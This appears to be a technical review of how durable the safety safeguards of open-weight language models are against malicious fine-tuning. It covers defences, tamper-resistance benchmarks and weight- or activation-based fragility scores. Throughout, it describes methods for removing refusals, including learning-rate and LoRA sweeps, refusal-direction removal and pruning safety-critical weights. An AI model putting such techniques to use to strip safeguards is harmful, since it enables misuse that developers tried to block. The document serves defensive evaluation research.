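$$\lambda\,E_{\text{tasks}}(\theta) + \max_{d \in D} E_{\text{behaviour}}(\theta + d)$$

Here $d$ is a change to the weights or activations, $D$ is the set of changes the developer has allowed for, $E_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the error on safe and useful behaviour, $E_{\text{tasks}}$ is the error on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the ordinary tasks count. Training makes the model safe under the worst change in $D$. An attacker who keeps training may eventually move the model outside $D$, which the objective doesn't cover. Some other defences, such as TAR, simulate a short attack during training. Others try to make harmful training destroy the model's general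 ability.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

Even a good defence could allow a small rise in harmfulness, so a rise alone is weaker evidence of failure than a comparison with the undefended models. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Many of the defences therefore delayed the attack little or not at all, and an attacker would not have needed three passes to get past them.

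The clearest exception was VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model is most likely to forget. With VAA, Zephyr-7B-β's harmfulness score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate, but the model was much less capable. It scored 0.425 on a set of general questions before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate.

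In some other runs, the attack brought back harmful behaviour but damaged the model. At the highest learning rate, Zephyr with the CTRAP defence went from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness, while its general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That relative drop of about 13% is slightly more than a 10% limit like TamperBench's would allow. VAA defended Qwen3-8B more convincingly. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, and general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is about the level of guessing. By contrast, Llama-2 with Vaccine lost its protection and became more capable, as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and the general score from 0.451 to 0.537.

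Zloczower and colleagues used one attack dataset and one seed. Another seed or a longer attack might break VAA on Zephyr. The early measurements come from runs whose learning-rate schedule was set for all 3,375 steps. An attacker who planned a short run would choose a shorter warmup and might succeed sooner than in these runs.

### Measuring the whole attack

A curve of harmfulness over time contains more information than its endpoint, but it is harder to compare across models. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce it to one number, the tamper resistance integral. If $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the length of the attack, the integral is

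$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Multiplying the two gives a model little credit for safety if it has become useless. The published values are all below 1, so they are effectively averages over the attack.

The integral is higher when a safeguard takes longer to fail. Suppose the product of safety and capability is 0.4 until a safeguard fails and 0.2 afterwards. If the safeguard fails after 400 of 500 steps, the average is 0.36. If it fails after 50 steps, the average is 0.22. Both models end in the same state, but Dahlgren and Muhamed want to give credit for the longer resistance.

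The evaluation tested eleven models with four attack datasets, using full training for 500 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with a score of 0.358. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during safety training, came third with 0.321. TAR came last with 0.145 because its general ability was very low, despite its high safety score.

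The integral behind this ranking describes a model's average state during one type of attack, while a sweep estimates the most harm an attacker could get from any of the permitted attacks. A real attacker can train past the point where the safeguard fails or change the learning rate. If a model resists 500 steps at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ but fails quickly at a higher rate, it could rank first on the integral and still have a very bad worst case.

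Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that the integral captures an intrinsic property of a model, because the rankings were stable when they changed the attack data and the batch size. They did not vary the learning rate or schedule, or try LoRA. Even changing the batch size lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.314 to 0.292. The drop is small compared with the gap between first and last place, but it is enough to move the model below the one ranked sixth, which scored 0.297.

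Using wrong answers to measure safety is also a problem, because a model can give them without having a safeguard. Eight of the eleven models were ordinary releases without a special defence. A model with a steady capability of 0.7 that gets half the biology questions wrong throughout the attack scores 0.35, close to the top of the ranking, even though it may never have had a safeguard on that knowledge for the attack to remove.

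### PATCHER and its developers' own attacks

Defences have kept appearing despite these results. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which rehearses longer attacks than TAR at a lower cost. In each of 15 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

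$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the error on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack's changes added. TAR simulates a new attack for every update, but PATCHER reuses one $\delta$ for all 1,000 steps.

In the main test, PATCHER's developers attacked a Qwen2.5-1.5B model defended with PATCHER, using full training on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems and five seeds. Compared with ordinary safety training, PATCHER reduced the rate of harmful answers by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks. These harmful examples came from the same source as the data used to build the defence. When they came from a different source, Toxic-DPO, the rate on AdvBench, one of the three benchmarks, was 71.4% with PATCHER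 and 76.1% with ordinary safety training.

The developers also attacked PATCHER in other ways. The table shows some of their published results, as the percentage of harmful requests answered, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9 | 64.4 |
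| Different optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Different optimizer (Muon) | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| LoRA, original learning rate | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, learning rate five times higher | 67.5 | 61.0 |

A higher learning rate removed most of PATCHER's protection. PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training, but its advantage shrank from about 30 percentage points to about 15 with full training and to less than 7 with LoRA. The developers acknowledge the weakness and suggest rehearsing attacks with more varied learning rates and optimizers.

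A weak attack can easily make a model's safeguards look more durable than they are. In the rows for Muon and for LoRA at the original learning rate, even the model with ordinary safety training looks durable. A tester who ran only that LoRA attack on PATCHER might have reported that PATCHER blocked more than 99% of harmful requests.

These published results make PATCHER's claim easier to judge than the original claims for RepNoise and TAR. But most of the attacks used the main test's mixture, in which only a fifth of the examples were harmful. TamperBench's jailbreak-tuning attacks use only harmful examples, since someone working on downloaded weights has no reason to hide them.

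### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can also assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and ask what they could then do with the model. OpenAI did this before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that an assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways malicious parties could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

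Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and applied OpenAI's own best methods to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

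First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With little tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. By the standard used for TamperBench, that is a successful attack, and it shows that the model's refusals were not durable.

They then trained gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight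 model, with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Because the safeguard had already failed, that decision rested on the model's limited capabilities.

The same approach would lead to a different decision for a more capable model whose refusals were equally fragile. In their comparison with other open models, Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

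This kind of test also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The OpenAI team had far more resources per attack than a typical sweep, but they tried far fewer approaches, and a later attacker with better training methods can use the same weights.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), which covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model released with open weights. Meta did so because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It evaluated the model as released and found that the model generally performed at or below the level of three existing open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on tests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

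If the new model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, fragile safeguards matter less. But Meta observed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a cybersecurity challenge instead of carrying out the steps, possibly because of their safety training. Fine-tuning could remove this behavior and change how the new model compares with existing ones. Meta says a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, and plans to add it to future reports. The assumption about unskilled users is also hard to defend for open weights, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

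### What a sweep leaves open

Some tampering needs no fine-tuning, so even an exhaustive fine-tuning sweep would cover only part of the threat. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models defended with TAR and SEAM, another defence against harmful fine-tuning, remained vulnerable to simple attacks of this kind. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other open-weight models and recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

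The strength of a fine-tuning sweep depends on what it searches. If only 1% of the configurations in the search range would break a safeguard, 40 random trials would miss all of them about two thirds of the time. Optuna should do better than random choice because it uses earlier results to choose later trials. However, Hossain and colleagues set it to maximise harmfulness alone and applied the 10% limit afterwards, so it may have used some trials on settings that ruined the model.

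The search also misses any attack outside its range. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Adding two more optimizers made no difference. An attacker with more data than the testers could therefore do more damage than their sweep found.

A sweep's result is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. For the undefended models that reached 0.86 to 0.90, the bound is already close to the maximum of 1, so a better search could hardly change the conclusion that they are fragile. The uncertainty matters more when a sweep finds a low score, or when someone uses two scores to rank models. TAR's worst case was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but the sweep did not vary warmup length, and a longer warmup was part of the change that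 let Qi and colleagues break TAR reliably. The true gap between the two models could be smaller than 0.12, or zero.

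## Scores computed from a model's weights

A TamperBench sweep takes 320 training runs for each model. Several research groups have looked for evidence in the weights themselves, using scores that take only seconds or minutes to compute. The newer scores depend more on where in the model a change has happened.

### Random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, proposed an early score called VISAGE. They add random changes to a chat model's weights and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. The changed weights are $\theta + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a random direction, scaled so that in every layer it is as large as the layer's own weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each layer changes by a tenth of its size. At 20 points along each direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and recorded $S(\alpha)$, the percentage it answered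 without using a refusal phrase. VISAGE is the average remaining safety margin:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big], \qquad -0.5 \le \alpha \le 0.5, \quad S(\alpha) < 100$$

They average this over three random directions. A higher score is supposed to mean a more durable safeguard.

All four chat models in the study kept refusing harmful requests after small random changes to their weights, then abruptly lost their safety once the change passed a certain size. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". VISAGE measures the basin's depth but not its width, because the condition $S(\alpha) < 100$ leaves out every point where the model answers all the harmful requests. If one model refuses every harmful request up to $\alpha = 0.05$ and none beyond it, and another does the same up to $\alpha = 0.4$, both score 100.

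The VISAGE score ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the most durable, followed by Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Only two of the four models were fine-tuned to test this ranking against real attacks, Llama-2 (VISAGE 85.32) and Vicuna (73.26). After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The order agrees with the scores, but with two models there is a 50% probability of getting the order right by chance. Both models were also extremely fragile, which a reader could not have inferred from a score of 85.

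The ranking also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, which an attacker with the weights can change or remove. With their default prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 82.04 and Vicuna scored 77.37 (different from the 73.26 given for Vicuna above). When both used Llama-2's prompt, Mistral fell to 73.69 and Vicuna rose to 81.62.

A deeper problem is that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction has a typical size of

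$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, typically only about 0.00001 of a random change's length lies along any one direction, so a random change barely moves the model in the direction an attack would take. Refusals can survive random changes but disappear after a much smaller change chosen by following the gradient. Because VISAGE averages over directions, a good score doesn't rule out a single direction that would work for an attacker.

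Peng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to plot the course of a fine-tuning run. Random directions were nearly at right angles to it, so they used the straight line between the original and the fine-tuned weights. That line captures the loss of safety, although finding it requires running the attack first. VISAGE could still work if some common cause, such as more thorough safety training, made models resistant to both random changes and fine-tuning, but two fine-tuned models are too few to tell.

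### Distance from the original model

Another idea is to measure how far unlearning moved a model's weights, which a developer can do by comparing the weights from before and after. If they barely moved, further training might easily move them back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They could retrain these classifiers from scratch without the unwanted images, so they knew exactly what a model that had never learned those images looks like.

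The team's main forget set (the data a model should forget) consisted of unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was around 50%, about the same as for the model retrained from scratch. The team then fine-tuned the models on the retain set, here the rest of the training data. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of them. The retrained model stayed at about 50%.

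For each method, they measured the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted the attack better. The team then designed methods to increase this distance, and two of them were among the most resistant. This is better evidence than the pattern alone, because resistance improved when they increased the distance. However, they gave no correlation coefficient, and the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

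One of the two methods adds random noise to every weight and then retrains on the retain set. The noise erases much of what the model has learned, and the retraining restores only the part that the developer wants. Without the retraining, the weights would be just as far from the original.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the distance a model's weights move can be a badly misleading measure of durability. They added only noise to part of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This moved the weights by 404, compared with 26 for RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted material. Going by distance, the noisy model should have been far more durable. But it had hardly forgotten anything, as its accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP had only fallen from 58.3% to 56.2%. Training on the retain set then lowered its accuracy slightly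 rather than raising it, since there was no lost knowledge to bring back.

Distance has the further drawback that it can change when someone rescales the weights without altering any of the model's outputs.

### How FRAG works

Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights have changed. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), released in August 2026, is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

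To compute it, they run 128 short texts from each set through the original model and record how active each input channel is. A channel is one of the numbers that enter a layer. Let $x_j^f$ be the activity of channel $j$ on the forget texts and $x_j^r$ its activity on the retain texts. The weight $W_{ij}$, which connects channel $j$ to output $i$, then gets two importance values:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

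The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight has a high $F$, and is forget-critical, if it is large and its channel is more active on the forget texts. A high $R$ makes it retain-critical. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. It is close to 1 when the large entries fall in the same places, and it does not depend on the overall size of the change.

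For example, suppose a layer has two weights of equal size. The first weight's channel is twice as active on forget texts as on retain texts, and the second weight's channel is half as active on forget texts as on retain texts, so $F = (2, 0.5)$ and $R = (0.5, 2)$. An edit that changes only the first weight has $D = (1, 0)$. Its cosine is 0.97 with $F$ and 0.24 with $R$, so FRAG is 0.73. An edit that changes both weights equally has a cosine of 0.86 with each, so FRAG is 0.

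The subtraction is meant to catch indiscriminate damage. The first cosine was about 0.38 for the noisy Qwen model, higher than the 0.22 for a model that Chen and colleagues had selectively pruned. After the subtraction, the noisy model scored 0.39 and the pruned one 9.2. (They report FRAG as a percentage, so 9.2 means a difference of 0.092 between the cosines.) The correction is incomplete, though. RMU did lower the model's accuracy but scored only 0.19, so the noisy model, which forgot almost nothing, still scores higher than one that had unlearned something.

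Their argument for why FRAG should predict an attack starts from a single layer that computes $y = Wx$. If $L$ is the error on the attack data, the gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

If channel $j$ is inactive on the attack data, then $x_j = 0$ and the gradient is zero. Training on that data doesn't change the weight, so any change made by unlearning remains. An attacker who has only retain data would therefore struggle to reverse changes to weights whose input channels are active only on the forget texts.

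Few weights are separated this cleanly. A channel that is twice as active on the forget texts is still active on the others, so its weights still receive gradients. AdamW also rescales updates, so a weight with weak but steady gradients can move about as far as one with strong gradients. The argument also applies to each weight separately, but an attack can compensate by changing other weights. Chen and colleagues call the argument local and first-order, and add that it weakens when the attacker has forget data, because that data makes the inactive channels active again.

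### The published correlations

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies. Chen and colleagues had two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, unlearn a "forget set" of 1%, 5% or 10% of the biographies. Three of the unlearning methods, GradDiff, NPO and RMU, make dense updates, which spread small changes over most of the weights. The other two, the existing Selective Pruning and the team's own Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), set a few selected weights to zero. Applying the five methods to each model and forget set produced 30 checkpoints.

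They attacked each checkpoint by training it for one pass on the forget and retain data together, and measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, the share of a text that the model can complete by itself. A model that needs the first 40 words of a 100-word answer to reproduce the remaining 60 has an extraction strength of about 0.6.

FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance (a good durability score should correlate negatively with recovery). The team then removed the FRP checkpoints, in case FRAG favoured the method built on the same principle. Across the remaining 24 checkpoints, FRAG's correlation was −0.74, while distance's weakened to −0.10. FRAG took 25 seconds on the smaller model, and the shortest attack took about half an hour.

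The results for individual methods look much weaker than these, which look excellent for a score that takes little compute. The table gives averages for the 1-billion-parameter model over the three forget sets and three kinds of attack. It includes gradient ascent, which the correlations leave out.

| Method | Type of update | FRAG | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Dense | 0.000 | 0.122 |
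| Gradient ascent | Dense | 0.002 | 0.193 |
| GradDiff | Dense | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| RMU | Dense | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| Selective Pruning | Pruning | 0.393 | 0.079 |
| FRP | Pruning | 3.159 | 0.029 |

FRAG ranks the four dense methods in exactly the wrong order. RMU has the highest score of the four but recovers the most. The order is also reversed on the 3-billion-parameter model, apart from a tie between NPO and gradient ascent.

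Four methods would fall into exactly reversed order by chance once in 24 times, and the scores differ only in the third decimal place, so the reversal is weak evidence that a higher FRAG makes a dense update more fragile. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates dense methods only coarsely. Their appendix lists scores and recovery for individual checkpoints, and the rank correlation between the two across the 18 dense checkpoints is about +0.1, so FRAG gives essentially no information about recovery among dense updates.

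### What the pooled correlation hides

A correlation can be strong across a mixed group even if it is absent within each part of the group. Among toddlers and adults together, height correlates with vocabulary, but taller adults don't know more words. The FRAG checkpoints also fall into two distinct groups. Every dense checkpoint scores below 0.02, and every pruned one scores above 0.2. Recovery averages about 0.40 for the dense checkpoints and 0.12 for the pruned ones. Any score that separates pruned checkpoints from dense ones will therefore correlate with recovery here, whether or not it measures anything else.

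The table compares FRAG with a label that records only whether a checkpoint was made by pruning, which is one way to see how much FRAG adds. FRAG's correlation is recalculated from the values in the appendix.

| Predictor of recovery | All 30 checkpoints | 24 without FRP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (published) | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| FRAG (published) | −0.78 | −0.74 |
| FRAG (recalculated) | −0.60 | −0.30 |
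| Pruned or not | −0.64 | −0.44 |

The label does slightly better than the recalculated score. A developer already knows whether a model was pruned, without computing anything.

The recalculation also fails to reproduce the published correlations for FRAG. The same procedure gives exactly the published figures for distance, so the difference probably lies in the FRAG scores. Rounding can't explain it. Several dense checkpoints share a printed score of 0.003, but even if their true values fell in the most favourable order, the correlation over all 30 checkpoints would reach only −0.64. The team may have used more than one version of the score. When they compare importance measures in the appendix, they describe FRAG's as the weight multiplied by its activity on the forget texts, without dividing by its activity on the retain texts. It isn't safe to rely on the −0.78 figure until someone recomputes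 the scores from the checkpoints.

On the smaller model's 15 checkpoints, the published correlation depended on the importance measure, ranging from −0.92 with FRAG's own measure to +0.57 with one based on squared gradients. Since a reasonable alternative measure reverses the sign, the result needs a test on new models, because FRAG's measure may have done best partly because it suits these 15 checkpoints.

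Removing FRP eliminates only part of the circularity. Selective Pruning also selects parts of the model that are more active on forget texts than on retain texts, so it makes the kind of edit that FRAG is designed to score favorably. The 24 remaining checkpoints still mostly test whether one such method beats three dense methods.

The attack that uses only retain data is a fairer test of the gradient argument, because the argument covers that case. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Selective Pruning had an average FRAG of 0.941, more than a hundred times the scores of NPO and RMU. Yet its extraction strength rose by 0.112, compared with 0.026 for NPO and 0.068 for RMU. On the smaller model, however, Selective Pruning recovered less than either method.

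No one has yet reported FRAG scores for models defended with TAR or RepNoise. Both defences train the weights by gradient descent, so their updates are probably dense, and FRAG has done worst on dense updates.

### FRP as an unlearning method

The case for FRP doesn't depend on FRAG being a good predictor. FRP ranks the weights in each row of a layer by how forget-critical they are, subtracts a penalty for retain-critical ones and adds a bonus for size. It then sets the top-scoring 3% of weights in the model's feed-forward layers to zero.

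Chen and colleagues compared FRP with RMU at settings that left the models about equally useful. Under attack, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times less with FRP than with RMU. FRP also beat Selective Pruning, both when the two methods had removed the same share of weights and when they had moved the weights by the same distance. These comparisons suggest that the choice of weights matters, at least among pruning methods.

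FRP gives limited protection and substantially reduces the model's ability. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a relative loss of 15%. In a longer attack on the smaller Llama model, extraction strength with FRP reached 0.120 after one pass through the data and 0.752 after ten, compared with 0.137 and 0.820 with NPO. A model that had never seen the forgotten biographies reached 0.365 after ten passes. Much of the recovery therefore came from knowledge that FRP had not removed.

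### Low recovery without real forgetting

The target a score has to predict can also be misleading. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that a rise after an attack is hard to interpret when methods start from different levels. In the TOFU results, after the smaller model unlearned 1% of the biographies, the attack raised extraction strength by 0.079 with NPO and 0.072 with Selective Pruning, so the two methods look about equally durable. But NPO rose from 0.181 to 0.260, while Selective Pruning rose from 0.079 to 0.150. A fairer comparison uses checkpoints that have unlearned similar amounts, or looks at how much knowledge each one contains after the attack.

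Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, score how much unlearning has changed a model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight, they average the squared gradient over a set of texts, before and after unlearning, and then compute the relative change across all the weights they examine. They attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that versions with a larger change on the forget texts tended to recover more of what they had unlearned (a rank correlation of 0.65).

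Much of that pattern comes from models that had little to recover or little left working. Three checkpoints had barely changed and retained the hazardous knowledge, and their accuracy moved by less than one percentage point under attack. Another three had collapsed and regained at most 1.2 points. The five in between had unlearned something without collapsing, and regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points.

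Defining durability as low recovery would give the highest ratings to models that never forgot and models that no longer worked. Both kinds are easy to identify. The models that no longer worked had changed by more than 11% in their sensitivity on general text, and asking the questions before the attack reveals which models never forgot. Without both checks, a durability score's correlation with recovery doesn't mean much.

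### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

FRAG rests on the assumption that the location of a change determines whether it will last. For refusals, an earlier experiment tested a similar assumption directly. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They estimated the importance of a weight as

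$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

which approximates how much the error $L$ would change if the weight were zero. They computed this on refusals and on ordinary instructions, and kept the weights that ranked high for refusals only. Deleting less than 3% of the model's weights in this way raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to over 90%, and it could still do ordinary tasks reasonably well.

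Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that refusals appear to depend on would protect Llama-2-7B-Chat's safeguard during fine-tuning on harmless instructions. With only 10 examples, freezing 48% of the weights reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, the model answered 94% whether or not those weights were frozen, and 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen.

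Training the remaining third of the model was enough to remove most refusals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, which would explain why protecting that mechanism does so little. A score based only on a safeguard's location in the model could miss those routes.

The result may not fully apply to unlearned knowledge. An attacker can remove refusals by making the model more compliant in general, but has to recover particular facts to undo unlearning, and there may be fewer ways to do that. Wei and colleagues also propose measuring brittleness by the sparsity of safety-critical weights, reasoning that a safeguard that depends on few weights is easy to remove. They studied only two models from one family and didn't compare sparsity with the results of attacks, so nobody knows whether less sparse safeguards last longer under fine-tuning.

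## Scores computed from a model's activations

A model's activations depend on the text it is processing, so a score based on them can compare how the model responds internally to harmful and harmless requests. The Overlap Score in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also needs the fine-tuning update, so nobody can compute it before choosing an attack. The Geometric Fragility Score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in *Skin-Deep*, needs only the released model, its base version and a set of prompts.

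### How the Geometric Fragility Score works

Lee and colleagues gave the aligned model and its base version 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching lengths. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt.

They then looked for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the activations, along which the aligned model varies a lot and the base model varies little. If $\Sigma_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell^0$ describe how the two models' activations vary across the prompts at layer $\ell$, the chosen direction $v_\ell$ is the vector of length 1 that maximises

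$$v^\top\left(\Sigma_\ell - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^0\right)v$$

With $\alpha$ set to 100, variance in the base model lowers a direction's score 100 times as much as the same variance in the aligned model raises it. A direction with a variance of 50 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model scores $50 - 100 = -50$. One with variances of 2 and 0.01 scores $2 - 1 = 1$, so it ranks higher. Lee and colleagues picked 100 from eight values because it best separated harmful from harmless prompts, so they did not tune it to match fine-tuning results.

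Next, they measured how far apart the two groups of prompts lie along $v_\ell$. The separation $d_\ell$ is the difference between the groups' average positions, in standard deviations. They also computed a refusal direction $r_\ell$, which runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing such a direction can stop a model from refusing. The score discounts any separation that lies along this known direction, gives later layers more weight, and adds up the results over all $L$ layers:

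$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

For example, a separation of 3 at the last layer adds 2.4 to the score if the cosine is 0.2 and 0.6 if it is 0.8. The same separation halfway through the model would add half as much.

A higher score is supposed to mean a more fragile safeguard, but the reason isn't obvious. The score rises when a model distinguishes more clearly between harmful and harmless requests, as one might expect a well-protected model to do. It falls when the separation between them lies along the refusal direction, although an attacker would try to remove that direction. Lee and colleagues say they have not shown that the overlap between the separation and the refusal direction itself protects a model against fine-tuning. The score therefore has to be justified by how well it predicts the results of attacks.

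The score also depends on the prompt format. The published ranking of 16 models uses prompts without the chat format these models normally receive. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B ranks first, and its separation peaks in the later layers. When Lee and colleagues added the chat format, the peak moved to the first of the model's 32 layers. They warn that a peak there may reflect the format of the input.

### Removing the directions

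A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without having anything to do with refusal. It might only register that a prompt mentions weapons, for instance. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing a direction from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

They did this for the direction used in the score, the refusal direction, the direction of greatest overall variation, and a random direction. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

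| Model | Nothing removed | Score's direction | Refusal direction | Greatest variation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 17 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 86 | 68 | 84 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 96 |

Removing a random direction made almost no difference to refusals, but in four of the six models, removing at least one of the other directions clearly reduced them. The larger drops are therefore not just a result of disturbing the model. This is good evidence that refusal can depend on a few directions.

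The evidence for the specific direction used in the score is much weaker. Removing it clearly reduced refusals only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, which isn't in the ranking. SOLAR's refusal rate fell from 22% to 11%, which is within the margin of error, and Llama refused slightly more often after the removal. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused so rarely to begin with that the test could hardly detect any effect.

### The fine-tuning test

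Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven of the ranked models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They then gave each model 50 harmful requests and used phrase matching and a safety classifier to count how many it answered. The table shows the percentage answered at some of the training-set sizes.

| Model | Fragility score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples | 200 examples |
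|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

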